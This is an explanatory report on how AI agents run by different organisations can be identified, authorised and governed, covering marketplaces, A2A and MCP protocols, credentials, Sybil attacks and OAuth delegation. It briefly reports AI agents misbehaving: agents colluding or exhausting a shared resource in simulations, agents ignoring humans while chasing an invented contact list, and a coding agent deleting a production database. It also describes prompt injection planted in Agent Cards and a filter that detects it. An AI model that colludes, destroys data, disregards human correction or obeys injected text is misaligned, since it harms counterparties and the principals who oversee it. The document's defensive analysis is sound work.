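# Mechanisms for constraining how AI agents from different organisations coordinate

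## What changes when AI agents from different organisations work together?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts using the tools it has and observes the result. The person or organisation that sets the goal is the agent's principal. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal is accountable for what it does. When agents with different principals interact, each agent, together with its principal, is the other's counterparty. The organisational boundary between them is the limit of what each principal can instruct, log and shut down.

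Several mechanisms can constrain dealings between agents from different organisations: proof of identity, rules for delegating authority, enforced permissions, payment approvals, shared records, sanctions, revocation (withdrawing a permission before it expires), and contract and law. These are governance primitives, the basic parts of larger systems of rules.

In a hypothetical trade, a pump manufacturer runs a buying agent that orders bearings, a supplier runs a selling agent that quotes prices and accepts orders, and a freight firm runs an agent that books space on lorries. The firms trade through an online marketplace, whose operator registers them, passes messages between their agents and settles disputes under terms that all three have signed. The manufacturer can rewrite its own agent's instructions or switch it off, but it cannot do either to the other firms' agents.

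### Three settings, and what a firm loses in each

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. It sorts deployments into three settings by how much common governance binds the agents that interact, based on the pair that shares the least.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose the manufacturer also has a stock agent that reports shortages to the buying agent, and an accounts agent that checks invoices. The firm can read all three logs, undo a wrong stock entry, and test the three agents together in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) before they handle real money. Things can still go wrong, as in a mid-2025 episode that Reid and colleagues recount from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. One agent invented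 a list of 93 contacts, a second created an empty file named after it, and four agents then spent four days looking for the contents while humans told them that no list existed. Because Sage controlled the whole environment, a human had the power to end the search and eventually did so.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The marketplace is an example, since its terms bind the firms and its servers carry the messages. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a shared international framework covers both countries. An "organisation" here can be as small as a division or a team, provided it has its own authority over its agents.

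Here the manufacturer receives a quote but cannot inspect the selling agent's model, instructions or logs. Even when both agents fill in a shared message format correctly, they can mean different things by the same field. In a field marked "deadline", the supplier may mean the day the bearings leave its warehouse, while the manufacturer means the day they arrive.

The manufacturer also loses the ability to reverse its agent's actions on its own. Once the buying agent has placed an order, the supplier sets stock aside and the freight firm commits a lorry, and only they can undo that. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through a negotiation lasting several days that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.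 The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed.

Testing becomes harder too. The manufacturer can't run the supplier's agent in a sandbox, so it needs the other firms' cooperation to test the whole system. Without that, it can test against simulated sellers, but the results will be about as reliable as its guesses about how the real ones behave.

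In an open environment, no shared rules bind the agents. If the marketplace has no bearings and the buying agent finds a seller on the public internet, the manufacturer may not know who that seller is, or whether ten sellers are one firm. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them. There is no dispute desk to reverse a bad order, though a court might if the manufacturer can find out whom to sue. Joint testing makes little sense when the counterparties are strangers and keep changing. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any counterparty in this environment may be hostile. A firm can then restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or have it deal through voluntary standards and public infrastructure, which they judge largely immature.

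They also hold that a firm enters a setting by deciding to deploy there, but one of their own cautions describes how a firm can change settings without deciding to. A supplier may build a sales assistant for human customers, treat it as a system it governs alone, and later find that customers have begun to send their own agents, which nobody can force them to disclose.

### Limits on one agent and limits on several

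A principal can check a limit on its own agent, such as a ceiling of $20,000 per order, by looking only at that agent's actions. When a limit covers the combined actions of several agents, detecting a breach usually requires logs from several firms.

Suppose every firm in the bearing trade has set sensible limits for its AI agent. The buying agent may spend up to $20,000 on an order. Every twelve hours it checks whether two weeks' supply is in stock or confirmed for delivery, and orders more if it isn't. The selling agent may raise its price by up to 5 per cent when orders come close together. The freight agent may hold a load for up to two days to fill a lorry.

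The buying agent orders $15,000 worth of bearings, and the freight agent holds them back to wait for more cargo. Twelve hours later the delivery is still unconfirmed, so the buying agent orders the same quantity again. The selling agent treats the repeat order as a sign of rising demand and raises its price by 5 per cent. The freight agent holds the second load with the first. This happens twice more. After two days a full lorry leaves with four times the bearings that the manufacturer needed, at a total price of about $64,650. The most expensive single order is about $17,360, well under the ceiling. Every agent has stayed within its limits, although no principal approved the overall result.

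Individual limits on the buying, selling and freight agents allow every combination of the acts that each agent may perform. They guarantee an acceptable result only if the principals would accept all of those combinations. Each principal can restrict only its own agent, so to rule out one bad combination through individual limits, a principal must forbid its agent an act outright. This also rules out every harmless combination that includes the act.

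Some harmful joint results are easy to prevent. A weekly ceiling on total spending would have stopped the runaway orders, because the damage shows up in the manufacturer's own accounts. Other joint results look like success from inside each firm. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of profit-seeking language-model agents run rival firms in a simulated market. In half of the 90 runs without outside governance, the agents ended up colluding severely, coordinating in ways that benefited them at others' expense. Reid and colleagues point to GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a common resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably. Both results come from simulations, so they show that the effect can occur, but not how often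 it occurs in real trade.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, concludes that agents that are each safe and reliable do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. Attribution, or establishing who caused an outcome, also becomes harder. When harm arises from many individually reasonable acts, there may be no decisive step for an investigator to find, even with perfect records.

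### Making an act impossible, or punishing it

Researchers worked on rules for software agents long before language models. The field of normative multi-agent systems represents obligations and prohibitions explicitly, so that a program can read and check them. Engineers implement this approach as an electronic institution. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable specification of roles and rules, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. The bearing marketplace could work as an electronic institution.

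*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) distinguishes two ways to give such rules effect, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement detects violations and reacts to them. For example, the marketplace uses regimentation if its server drops every order that lacks a price, so that no agent can place one. It uses enforcement if its terms require dispatch within three days and the operator suspends suppliers that miss the date.

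Prevention is the stronger of the two, but it is often unavailable. It works by controlling agents' access to the resources or channels they need, as *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) explains, so it can block a forbidden act but cannot compel a required one. A message filter, for example, cannot make an agent load a lorry. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that hard constraints leave no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. Similarly, a manufacturer whose production line has stopped may well want its agent to exceed the usual ceiling. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007), Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues objected that the systems of their day relied mostly on constraints and so severely limited what agents could do on their own.

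Enforcement keeps the flexibility, but it works only if someone detects the violation and identifies who committed it, and if the penalty matters to the violator. *Governing Governance* describes how one penalty can back up another. A train passenger without a ticket owes a fine, and if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard removes them from the train. With AI agents, the final penalty has to fall on a principal, because an agent can disappear and come back under another name, and neither dismissal nor liability deters it.

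Neither approach would have stopped the runaway bearing orders, because no agent broke a rule. Somebody has to notice the bad result and write a new rule, a task that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call meta-governance. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) sketches software for this task, in which one component monitors and sanctions violations while another checks whether the system is meeting its overall objectives and revises the rules if it is not. Between firms, the task is as much political as technical, because the marketplace operator sees all the orders but the firms must have agreed beforehand on how the terms can change.

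### What passes between the agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called a server lists tools, with the name, description and inputs of each. The agent's software sends a call with those inputs filled in and receives a result. The buying agent might use MCP to look up how many bearings are in the manufacturer's warehouse. Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, a software vendor's guide, describes an MCP call as local and taking milliseconds, which fits the warehouse lookup. But agents can also connect to public servers that strangers maintain, as Reid and colleagues describe, and then an MCP call crosses an organisational boundary too.

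Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google originally developed, connects one agent to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four objects. An Agent Card is a machine-readable profile that gives the agent's identity, abilities, network address and method of authentication, which checks that a party is who it claims to be. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. A Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is what the task produced. The buying agent would fetch the selling agent's card, open a task for a quote, exchange messages for an hour or a day, and receive the quote as an artifact. It would never see the selling agent's tools, memory or model. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a goal, so the lack of visibility between organisations is partly deliberate. The four objects do not establish whether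 a card is genuine (Mastra lists forged cards among the things that go wrong) or whether the buying agent has authority to spend the money. Many of the mechanisms for checking these things use hashes, signatures and tokens.

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in a price gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A firm that has kept the hash of an order can therefore check later whether someone has altered the order, though it cannot tell from the hash alone who wrote it.

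A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. To sign an order, its software computes the order's hash and combines it with the private key. The supplier's software then uses the public key to check that the signature fits the order. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The text may still be false. Reid and colleagues note that a firm that signs a log commits itself to the accuracy of the record, but the signature does not prove that the recorded action happened.

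A token is a digital pass that a service accepts as proof of authority, usually for a limited time. The marketplace might check the buying agent's identity once and issue a token that is valid for one hour and only for placing orders. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the server checks the token instead of repeating the identity check. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one until it expires.

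### How common such dealings are, and what evidence exists

Available accounts suggest that interactions in which every party uses an agent were still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. The two dominant kinds of deployment were internal agents, such as coding assistants, whose output can be checked by staff or software, and customer-facing agents that work under strict guardrails on tasks such as turning submitted documents into structured data. Firms had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, even internally.

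Most examples of agents working across firms have an agent on one side and a person on the other. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human representatives. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for operators including DHL, mostly with people acting for the carriers. The bearing trade therefore goes a short step beyond working systems. Marginal exceptions include open-source projects, where contributors already use their own coding agents on a common codebase, and company services, where consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users".

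These consultations were small, with ten people thanked by name, and they gave no counts of deployments. As recently as 2 September 2026, when announcing the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, Marta Bieńkiewicz also placed complex interactions between different actors' agents in the near future.

Because there are so few deployments to study, claims about the mechanisms rest on five kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others. Field use, such as Pactum's negotiations, shows that firms find a system good enough to run, but it seldom shows what would have happened without a given safeguard. An incident, such as the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live production database, proves that a failure can happen but gives little idea of how often, since firms rarely publish the failures they catch in-house. A controlled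 experiment, such as the one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, can isolate the effect of one mechanism, but in a market much simpler than a real one.

A formal proof establishes that something must hold within a mathematical model. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* models agents as a transition system, a set of states and the moves between them, in which prevention removes some paths altogether. A theorem about this model holds for a real marketplace only as far as the software matches the model. Proofs leave a lot uncovered, and the case for those parts rests on argument. Reid and colleagues draw many of their controls by analogy from financial markets, computer security and staff management. They offer these controls as options to choose from, without measuring how well each one works between firms.

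## How can an agent prove who it belongs to?

A signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed an order, but not who that holder is. Before the supplier can treat the key as the manufacturer's, someone the supplier already trusts must confirm that it is. The buying agent must also show that it holds the key when it asks for a quote.

### One authentication, step by step

Suppose the marketplace operator acts as the issuer, the party that vouches. The manufacturer's software creates a key pair for the buying agent and sends the public key to the operator. The operator confirms that the request comes from the manufacturer, for example by checking the request against the contract the manufacturer signed when it joined. The operator then signs a short statement that this public key belongs to the manufacturer's buying agent until Friday. The signed statement is a credential,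 and the supplier can check it because it already has the operator's public key.

When the buying agent contacts the selling agent, the software on the two sides goes through five steps:

1. The buyer's software sends the credential.
2. The supplier's software checks the operator's signature, the expiry date and whether the operator has withdrawn the credential. Passing this check shows that the operator linked the key to the manufacturer. It doesn't show who is calling, since anyone who has seen the credential can copy it.
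3. The supplier's software sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The buyer's software signs the number together with the supplier's name, using the private key.
5. The supplier's software checks that signature with the public key in the credential.

If the signature is valid, the caller currently has access to the private key. The fresh number prevents anyone from reusing a recording of an earlier exchange. The supplier's name prevents a dishonest seller from forwarding the supplier's challenge to the buying agent and presenting the answer as its own. The selling agent then proves its identity to the buyer in the same way.

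Ordinary software around the language model, not the model itself, holds the key and computes the signature. A careful firm keeps the key where the model cannot read it. Otherwise an attacker might extract it by prompt injection, which means planting text in the data an agent reads that the agent may follow as an instruction.

Many deployments skip the challenge and use an API key, a fixed string that the agent sends with every request. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use the service. People also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Ordinary tokens can likewise be used by anyone who obtains them. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk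 by tying the token to a private key, so that a thief needs both.

### What an identity names

"The manufacturer's buying agent" could mean the program that started at nine this morning, the language model behind it, the firm that runs it or the clerk who asked for the bearings. A credential can name any of these, and the supplier learns something different from each.

Identifying the specific running copy of an agent, or instance, matters when one copy misbehaves and the others are fine. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration as well as a model number. A counterparty could use the identifier to look up the system's safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They considered such identifiers most warranted for systems that can have large effects, such as by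 making financial transactions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also distinguished identity binding, which ties an agent to a legally recognised person or company, from certification, which backs a claim about how the agent behaves. A marketplace could do identity binding for all its members without certifying their agents.

The model is the hardest of the four to prove to an outsider. The manufacturer can sign a statement that its agent runs a certain model, but the signature only shows who made the statement. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which is stronger evidence. But if the model runs on an AI company's servers, that company would have to vouch for it.

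The operator is the party a supplier would pursue over an unpaid invoice, and the user is the person whose wishes the agent carries out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats the user as a separate problem. A service must establish that the agent's software is genuine and that a real user meant to give it these permissions. The first check can succeed while the second fails, as when a genuine buying agent acts for a clerk who has no purchasing authority.

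When a clerk gives the agent their own password, the supplier's records show that the clerk placed the order. NIST lists this credential sharing among the common bad practices of early deployments, because nobody can then tell the person's actions from the agent's. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise wants firms to model each agent as a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability (*Agentic Identity and Access Control*, 2026). SpruceID (2026), a credentials vendor, told NIST that an agent's identity data should include its owning organisation, the hardware and software it runs on, its permitted capabilities and a chain leading back to a responsible legal person. A single record with these details would answer most of the supplier's questions, but it would also disclose a good deal about the manufacturer.

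### Who issues the identity, and who can check it

A firm can issue credentials to its own programs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for naming running programs. In a typical installation, when a program asks for an identity, a service on its machine checks details such as which account started it and which software image it came from. If these match an entry the firm's administrators have registered, the service gives the program a short-lived certificate. The program needs no stored password, and other programs in the firm can check the certificate against the firm's public key.

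The supplier can't check the agent's credential until the two firms have exchanged public keys. Doing this pair by pair would take 4,950 exchanges for a marketplace of 100 firms, so it makes more sense for the operator to distribute the keys. SPIFFE is mature technology, and NIST names it, alongside the authorisation standard OAuth 2.0, as a way for enterprises to identify and authorise agents. NIST describes WIMSE, which builds on these standards for programs spread over several systems, as still emerging.

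A2A's Agent Cards work across firms from the start. The supplier publishes the selling agent's card at a fixed location on its own internet domain. A buyer that fetches the card over an encrypted web connection learns that it came from whoever controls the domain. If the supplier also signs the card, the buyer can check a copy found elsewhere, such as in a directory. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card and requires eight. The signature is optional, and so is the field that lists how callers must authenticate. The card identifies only the seller, so the buying agent has to prove its own identity separately, by one of the methods on that list.

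Web Bot Auth identifies the caller when an agent visits an ordinary website. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a line of text that anyone can copy. Under the draft design, the agent's operator publishes a public key on its domain. The agent's software signs parts of each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the domain. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. A short expiry time gives much of the protection of the random challenge without an extra exchange of messages. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes Web Bot Auth as the subject of an active working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Some companies have started before the text is final. OpenAI, for example, began signing its ChatGPT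 agent's requests in 2025.

Decentralised identifiers let an organisation create its own identifier without asking anyone for one. The manufacturer's software generates an identifier that leads to a public key and, depending on the variant, records this on a web domain, on a blockchain or nowhere. By itself, the identifier proves only that today's caller holds the same key as yesterday's. Other parties then add verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about whoever controls the identifier. A trade registry might confirm that the firm exists, and a bank might confirm that it has an account. The buying agent stores these credentials and presents them when a counterparty asks, so the bank need not learn which suppliers the manufacturer talks to.

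| Design | Who issues the identity | Who can check it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | The firm that runs the agent | Programs in that firm, and partners that have its public key | Established standard for workloads in general |
| Signed Agent Card | The firm that offers the agent | Anyone who trusts the firm's signing key | Part of A2A 1.0, but optional |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, through its domain | Any website that fetches the operator's key | IETF drafts, with some early use |
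| Decentralised identifier with credentials | The holder creates the identifier and outside issuers add credentials | Anyone who trusts those issuers | W3C standards for identifiers (2022) and credentials (version 2.0, 2025), with agent uses mostly at the proposal stage |

The buyer also has to find the seller's identity data, but A2A doesn't prescribe how. The address can come from a curated directory or a setting an engineer typed in. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a registry for very large numbers of agents. A small index would point to a signed record of an agent's capabilities, current addresses and withdrawal status, and some addresses could expire after as little as five minutes. Buyers could also fetch this record by a private route, whereas fetching an Agent Card reveals a buyer's interest to the seller because the card is on the seller's own server. *Beyond DNS* still rates Agent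 Cards as well suited to stable agents in a single marketplace, such as those in the bearing trade. *Identity*, the documentation for a separate project called AGNTCY, describes a common framework of verifiable credentials for agents, MCP servers and whole multi-agent systems.

### Extending old standards or starting again

People who work on agent identity disagree about how much existing identity technology can be kept. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the established login standards fundamentally inadequate for agents, because they were designed for human users and fixed machines, while many agents exist only briefly and depend on one another. NIST argues instead that most of the problems come from ignoring existing good practice.

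South offers a way to reconcile them. The white paper argues that the current version of OAuth works well for agents within a single trust domain, such as a company whose staff and tools all use one identity system, but may fall short when agents cross between domains or act with a high degree of autonomy. The manufacturer could thus keep its existing systems for the stock agent and still lack a good way to identify the buying agent to strangers. None of these positions rests on a comparative test. SpruceID has urged NIST to run one comparing OAuth with portable credentials, measuring how each scales, how it affects security, and how much upkeep it needs.

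NIST opened its own project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked industry how to identify agents and what information an identity needs. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026 the agency published ten design tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE.

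Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets' combined requirements. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. The tenets cover much more than identity because verifying an agent's identity stops few attacks by itself. For example, a firm also needs limits on delegation and permissions to prevent an attacker from misusing a trusted agent's authority.

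NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its project is meant to close the gap through laboratory demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide. So for now the tenets are a specification to build towards, and a supplier can't ask a counterparty to prove that it complies.

### How many deployed agents identify themselves

The best counts concern MCP servers. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible server addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

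About 41 per cent of the servers let any caller use their tools without authentication. Another 29 per cent used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30 per cent used OAuth, which lets a user allow a program to act on their account without giving it their password. Most of the open servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

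These figures overstate how often a server knows which agent is calling. An API key shows at most which account the caller is using. With OAuth, the server can learn which user gave permission, but the agent's software may stay anonymous. Many servers let any program register itself and receive an identifier immediately, and South warns that this fills a service with anonymous clients. Of the OAuth servers Zhou and colleagues found, 46 per cent advertised self-registration.

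The same team tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one security flaw in every one, including some that would let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample probably over-represents weaker servers, because the team had to exclude 316 behind strict corporate access controls. Still, the results show that a server can require authentication but implement it insecurely.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller survey from July, recorded authentication deficiencies in 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 92 per cent. This higher figure is not directly comparable with the larger study's. The survey separately tracks servers that run tools without any credential, so the 92 per cent is not a count of open servers. It also drew on a different sample, about 640 active servers gathered from package directories, code repositories and internet scans. Both studies covered only part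 of the total, which the survey cites as an estimated 21,000 or more MCP-related endpoints worldwide in May 2026, and neither could detect servers on private company networks.

Public A2A agents are far rarer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 Agent Cards, roughly one for every 116,000 domains. The method misses agents whose addresses firms exchange privately, as a manufacturer and its regular supplier probably would. Signatures and authentication are both optional, so a published card doesn't show that its owner uses either.

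When agents browse ordinary websites, a site can count the requests that carry a valid signature, but it cannot work out what share of all agent requests these represent unless it can also recognise unsigned agents. NIST notes that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from a human, especially when the agent uses the person's own login.

### Why reputation needs scarce identities

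A proven identity lets a marketplace keep a record of how each seller has behaved. The record deters cheating only if a cheat can't easily start again under another name. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate parties. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

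Suppose a seller on the bearing marketplace can take a $15,000 prepayment and send nothing. If it cheats, it loses the good record that would have brought it $12,000 in extra profit over the coming years. If a new account is free, cheating leaves the seller $3,000 better off. If the operator demands a $5,000 deposit and keeps it when a seller cheats, the seller loses $17,000 to gain $15,000, which leaves it $2,000 worse off.

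The calculation assumes that a good record takes years to build. With free accounts, the seller could also register 50 fake buyers, each of which places a $20 order with the seller and leaves a perfect rating. The seller gets the money back, so at a 1 per cent marketplace fee the whole record costs $10. A $5,000 deposit on every account would force the seller to tie up $250,000, but it would also keep out small honest firms. If the marketplace treats newcomers with suspicion instead, honest entrants are again disadvantaged, a problem that Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

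A better remedy is to count principals instead of agents. If the operator knows that all 50 buyers belong to one firm, it can treat their ratings as a single opinion, or ignore them if the firm is also the seller. This could matter a lot on Moltbook, which has about 88 agents for every identifiable human principal. The security firm Wiz examined an exposed Moltbook database in early 2026 and found that a simple script could register unlimited agents. A vote among Moltbook's agents would therefore be a poor measure of how many people held a view. The ratio doesn't show bad intent, since one person may have good reasons to run dozens of agents, and some registered accounts may be inactive.

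Several of the designs above offer little protection against one party posing as many. Agent Cards and Web Bot Auth tie an agent to a domain, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that domains are cheap to register. A decentralised identifier can be free. These designs can reliably show that two requests came from the same party, but not that two identities belong to different parties. To show that, an issuer has to tie each identity to something that is hard to multiply, such as a verified person or an established company. Even then, a determined fraudster can set up shell companies.

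### Objections to identifying agents

All of this depends on issuers, and no issuer of agent identities is widely trusted. Web browsers come with a list of organisations whose certificates they accept, but agents have no such shared list. Reid and colleagues write that their own controls depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards. South adds that vendors may each build a proprietary system, in which case developers would have to integrate with every one and security would vary between them.

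The objection is much weaker inside a marketplace, because the operator can issue identities under terms that every member has signed. Between strangers, the supplier could rely on different issuers for different facts, such as a company registry to confirm that the manufacturer exists and a bank to confirm that it has an account. Someone must still decide which registries and banks to trust, and firms in different countries may decide differently.

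An issuer also cannot make anyone take part. A person can run an openly available model on their own computer, where no AI company can attach an identifier. The usual reply is that services can choose whom to serve. A supplier might give price lists to anonymous agents but accept orders only from identified ones. This works where the service can tell that it is dealing with an agent. On a consumer website, a blocked agent can log in as its owner and click through the pages like a person. To prevent this, the site would have to make human visitors prove that they are human, which would shift the burden of identifying agents onto people. South also worries about the open web closing up, and regards reliable authentication of web agents as the way to prevent it. NIST concludes that users of consumer services will keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy to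 use.

If a buying agent gives its firm's name with every request for a quote, suppliers learn which parts the firm is short of. Selective disclosure reduces this problem by letting the agent prove one fact about its firm without revealing the others. In SD-JWT, a credential format that SpruceID suggests adapting for agents, the issuer signs a list of hashes instead of the facts themselves. Each hash covers one fact, such as the firm's name or credit limit, together with a random string. To prove the credit limit, the agent reveals that fact and its random string. The supplier computes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but learns nothing about the name. Without the random strings, a supplier could hash the names of all likely customers and look for a match.

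Two sellers who compare records can still tell that they dealt with the same anonymous buyer, because the signed list of hashes is the same each time the agent presents it. The manufacturer can avoid this by obtaining a batch of credentials and using each one once. The issuer may also keep a record of the buyer's name and release it if there is a dispute. This arrangement protects the buyer from curious sellers but not from the issuer. Disclosing less makes Sybil attacks easier to hide, unless the issuer guarantees that each firm holds only one identity in the marketplace.

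The broadest objection is that a proven identity gives no assurance of good conduct. An established supplier can sign an Agent Card that exaggerates what its agent does. An intruder who controls the supplier's systems can replace the card and may be able to sign the new one. The buyer's language model also reads the descriptions on a card, so they can carry a prompt injection before the two agents exchange any messages. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identified ten kinds of manipulation, including unsupported accuracy figures that raise an agent's ranking and a weather assistant that also offers cryptocurrency transactions.

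The researchers built a filter that inspects a card before the buying agent acts on it. When they planted attacks in real cards, the best language model in the filter caught 97.0 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, the nine models they tried caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent. The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and an attacker who knew the filter could adapt to it. A buyer therefore needs to check what a card contains as well as who signed it.

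Knowing a counterparty's identity makes some responses possible after it behaves badly. A supplier can refuse a known firm's next order, and a marketplace can withdraw the firm's credential or name the firm in a claim. These responses work only if the identity can be traced to a principal with something to lose.

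## How is authority handed from a person to an agent, and from agent to agent?

A supplier that has identified the manufacturer's buying agent must still check whether the agent may commit $15,000 of the manufacturer's money. That authority begins with a person, such as a purchasing clerk, and may pass through several agents before an order reaches the supplier. Each transfer is a delegation, in which one party gives another some of its authority within stated limits.

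### Borrowing a login or holding a token

The clerk could let the buying agent log in with the clerk's account. The agent could then do whatever the clerk can do on the marketplace, including changing the delivery address or approving invoices. Alternatively, the marketplace could issue the agent a token that names both the clerk and the agent and lists what the agent may do.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, in which an agent appears to be its user, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. If a clerk has an agent place an order by impersonation, the token names only the clerk. It can still be limited to one hour and one kind of purchase, but, as with a shared password, the records will not show that an agent placed the order. A delegation token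 lets an investigator see that the clerk gave the authority and the agent used it.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth, if not adapted for agents, pushes firms towards worse arrangements, such as letting agents reuse the user's token or giving them API keys with broad access. OAuth assumes that a user is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. But agents often act long after the user has left, and they call several services in a single task.

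### How a clerk authorises an agent

An OAuth grant involves four parties. In the bearing trade, these are the clerk, the buying agent's software, the marketplace's ordering service and an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the marketplace. The usual sequence has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
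2. The clerk logs in there and approves the list. The agent never sees the password.
3. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each order, and the ordering service checks it before accepting the order.

A typical access token has a subject (the clerk), a client identifier (the buying agent), an audience (the ordering service, the only place that should accept the token), a scope (ordering bearings) and an expiry time. The authorisation server signs these fields, so the agent cannot change them.

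The sequence works less well when the agent needs a new permission while the clerk is away, such as at midnight. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission, the server sends the request to the clerk's phone, and the agent continues with other work until the clerk answers. However, people who receive hundreds of requests start to approve them without reading them. South also points out that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team. If the buying agent takes instructions in a group chat from a clerk who may spend $20,000 and an apprentice who may spend nothing, the firm has to work out its own rules for combining their permissions.

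In the OAuth sequence, a supplier has to trust the authorisation server's word that the clerk agreed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed adding a statement that the clerk signs. Their design uses three tokens:

- A user ID token from the clerk's login provider identifies the clerk.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
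- A delegation token, which the clerk signs, contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the permitted tasks and an expiry date.

A supplier that checks all three can establish that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person authorised. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the clerk's permission to a different agent.

The clerk also needs a practical way to state the permissions. South and colleagues suggest that the clerk write them in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into machine-readable rules, and review the rules before they take effect. They advise against relying on the ordinary-language version alone, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They left the robustness of the translation to future work, so this part of the proposal is supported only by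 argument.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Suppose the buying agent asks a sourcing agent, run by an outside firm that specialises in finding parts, to choose a supplier and place the order. If the buying agent handed over its own token, the sourcing agent would look like the buying agent. With token exchange, the buying agent's software instead asks the authorisation server for a new token. The main fields are:

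| Field | Meaning | In the bearing trade |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token (required) | On whose behalf the request is made | The token that represents the clerk |
| Actor token (optional) | Who will use the new token | The sourcing agent's credential |
| Audience or resource (optional) | Where the new token will be used | The marketplace's ordering service |
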